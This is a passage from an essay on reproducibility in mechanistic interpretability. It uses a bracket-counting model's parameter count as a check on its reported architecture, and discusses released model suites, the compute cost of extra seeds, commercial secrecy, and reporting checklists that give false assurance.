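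Other parts of the paper fill in most of the remaining rows, including some important details. For example, McCann trained one model in the first group of five normally, then copied its input and output weights into the other four and froze them, so the five were not independent runs. A second group of five shared no weights. Someone who read only that the study used "five seeds" could easily retrain the wrong version.

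The length of the training sequences also matters. The model counts unmatched brackets with 99.99% accuracy in sequences of 50–60 tokens when its training data include sequences that long. When McCann limited training sequences to 48 tokens, accuracy fell to about 95%.

### Using the parameter count as a check

McCann's table gives a total of 104,448 parameters. Anyone can check whether the listed parts add up to this number:

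| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 40 × 64 | 2,560 |
| Attention in two layers | 2 × 4 × 64 × 64 | 32,768 |
| MLPs in two layers | 2 × 2 × 64 × 256 | 65,536 |
| Token unembedding | 64 × 40 | 2,560 |
| **Listed matrices** | | **103,424** |
| **Stated total** | | **104,448** |

The difference is 1,024, or 16 vectors of length 64. Two of the missing parts appear in McCann's description of the task. Besides identifying the current token, the model outputs the number of unmatched brackets, from 0 to 8, and whether the sequence is still valid. These outputs need nine and two vectors, respectively. The remaining five could be the RMSNorm gains, with two in each layer and one before the outputs:

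(9 + 2 + 5) × 64 = 1,024

This matches exactly, but it is an inference, because the paper does not break down the total. The sum could also be (9 + 1 + 6) × 64, if the validity output used one vector instead of two and the model had a learned matrix for its six positional features but no counted gains. The first explanation is more likely because McCann describes the positional encoding as fixed. However, the first explanation requires a final normalization, which the set-up table does not clearly mention. Checking the code would resolve this.

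Someone rebuilding this model could use the total to catch some wrong guesses but not others:

| Wrong guess | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| MLPs with gates | +32,768 |
| Learned vectors for 64 positions | +4,096 |
| Tied embedding and unembedding | −2,560 |
| Biases in the attention and MLP layers | +1,152 |
| LayerNorm with biases instead of RMSNorm | +320 |
| Eight heads of dimension 8 instead of four of 16 | None |
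| GELU instead of ReLU | None |
| A different mask, seed or weight decay | None |

The parameter count has to be exact, because rounding it to the nearest 0.1 million would hide every change in the table. A mismatch shows that something in the description is missing or wrong, which a general promise of reproducibility cannot do, but a matching total does not prove that the description is complete.

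Readers can catch mistakes with even an approximate parameter count. McCann calls Pythia-70M "5× larger" than the bracket model, but with about 71 million parameters, it is roughly 680 times larger.

### What released models make possible

Several public releases let researchers repeat interpretability work without training a language model:

| Release | Contents | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
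| Pythia | Models with up to 12 billion parameters, 154 checkpoints per run, training code and data order | Reruns, reimplementations and studies of training; retraining for those who can afford it |
| PolyPythias | Ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with checkpoints | All of these, plus tests across seeds without new training |
| GPT-2 without LayerNorm | Altered versions of all four sizes | Reruns of the LayerNorm experiments; transfer tests of findings about ordinary GPT-2 |
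| Gemma Scope 2 | SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Reruns and reimplementations of feature studies; transfer tests of findings from other models |
| Open transcoders for Circuit Tracer | Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B | Reruns of published attribution graphs; transfer tests of findings about Claude |
| OpenAI's weight-sparse models | Small models trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero, and tools for viewing their circuits | Reruns and reimplementations of the circuit analyses |
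| InterpBench | 86 small transformers with known circuits | Tests of whether a method finds the right circuit |

With a released checkpoint, researchers can resolve most disputes about a rerun because they can all examine the same weights, but they cannot tell whether a finding would hold after retraining. If Sharma and colleagues had released only one of their main bracket models, successful reruns on that model would not have revealed the different circuit that another seed produced.

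PolyPythias is the most useful release for this purpose because van der Wal and colleagues have already retrained the models. A researcher who finds a circuit in one Pythia model can look for it in nine others of the same size. Trott tested previous-token heads this way and suggests OLMo 2, another family of open models, for similar work. But a finding that replicates across PolyPythias has been tested on only one architecture, one body of training data and models with up to 410 million parameters. All 50 models use partial RoPE and run attention and MLPs in parallel, so researchers can't test whether either choice affects a finding by comparing these models.

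Released SAEs and transcoders make it easy to examine the same features as another team, but a single released SAE does not show which features another training run would find. Outsiders can train more SAEs on Gemma 3 but cannot retrain the model itself, because Google has not released its training data.

OpenAI trained its weight-sparse models to make circuits easier to find. In an ordinary model, a neuron can read from every dimension of the residual stream, but in these models most of those connections have zero weight. This makes the models good test cases for interpretability methods. But a circuit found in one of them may not exist in an ordinary model, so researchers need to test whether the result transfers before applying it more widely.

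If two methods find different circuits in an ordinary model, there is no known correct circuit to check them against, and neither more seeds nor fuller records can solve this problem. InterpBench helps by providing models whose circuits are known. Lan and colleagues recommend trying methods on such models first, although a method that works there may still fail on a large language model.

### The cost of extra seeds

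Training extra seeds takes little compute for the small models in many interpretability studies, so there is little reason to publish only one seed at this scale. McCann estimates that, on a consumer graphics card, training five bracket models takes about six hours and analysing them takes another three.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 29 times as much as a 410-million-parameter one trained on the same data. Training nine more seeds at the larger size would take as much computation as training about 260 at the smaller one. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies, even though it does not involve retraining the model.

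A sensible standard would let the required number of seeds vary between papers. Researchers who can afford to train only one large model can say so, limit their claim to that model, and check the finding in smaller models with several seeds. The smaller models can show whether the finding is fragile, though they can't prove that the large one is typical.

### Commercial secrecy

Companies have commercial reasons not to publish an architecture, and regulation does not clearly require them to. The EU AI Act calls for AI systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret their output, but Lan and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much transparency this requires.

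Trott acknowledges that most models come without extra seeds or checkpoints, which makes it hard to test whether findings generalize. He argues that this doesn't make the question less important, and expects that solving the problem will require cooperation between institutions.

A company can disclose some helpful details without revealing its whole design. Anthropic, for example, reported the relative depth of the layer it analysed in Claude. A company could also say whether it had found the same feature in another of its training runs, or let an outside auditor see the full record in confidence. Even if it keeps the architecture secret, it should still report the settings of its interpretability method. Publishing most of the six details that Hong found missing would reveal little about how Claude is built.

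### Checklists and false assurance

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. Lin and Liu would have reviewers look for real tests, but this depends on reviewers having the time and knowledge to judge them.

McCann's paper shows that a standard can look strict but be easy to pass. Before analysing the bracket model, McCann set numerical pass marks for four tests of whether an explanation matched the model's behaviour, its weights, the effects of patching and the effects of ablation. The explanation passed the last three, but it could not have failed them. It was an annotated copy of the model's own weights, so the weights were bound to match, and the patching and ablation tests compared quantities that are mathematically equal, apart from small numerical errors. The explanation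 failed the behaviour test, with an error of 0.000174 against a limit of 0.0001.

McCann discloses all this and treats the three passes as checks on the code. When McCann ran the same tests on models trained from other seeds, the weight, patching and ablation tests failed every time. A summary saying only that "three out of four tests passed" would have been misleading.

Reporting standards are more useful when wrong answers are easy to detect. McCann tested the behaviour measure on a decoy, made by averaging some of the model's output weights, and the decoy's error was 977 times as large. The parameter count also makes wrong answers easy to detect. Authors can also generate the architecture record directly from the training code, which avoids the mismatches between papers and code that Second Look Research found.

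### Should good findings survive unreported changes?

Some researchers may object that a worthwhile finding shouldn't depend on details too minor for a paper to report. If induction heads appear under many positional schemes, optimizers and seeds, an unreported setting is unlikely to matter. On this view, demanding exact records could encourage researchers to reproduce fragile results instead of looking for general ones.

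This argument is reasonable for broad claims. For example, networks trained on modular addition nearly always use waves, across different architectures and training setups. But researchers established this by deliberately varying the architecture and training and recording each change. If nobody knows how two models differ, finding the same circuit in both shows only that it survived some unknown variation, and failing to find it in one of them is even harder to interpret.

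Some findings also don't need to be robust to be useful. Trott distinguishes research that seeks general laws from research that describes one case. A hospital that monitors a model through one of its features needs that feature to work in that model, even if no other training run would produce the feature. For that purpose, the exact checkpoint is the most important entry in the record, and the hospital would need to retest the feature after every update.

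Automated tools could eventually make it easy to analyse each new model from scratch, so researchers would have less need to generalize from old ones. Trott argues that researchers would still need to explain why some models share mechanisms and others don't. Records of architecture and training would then become more useful, because researchers could compare thousands of circuits with the choices that produced them.
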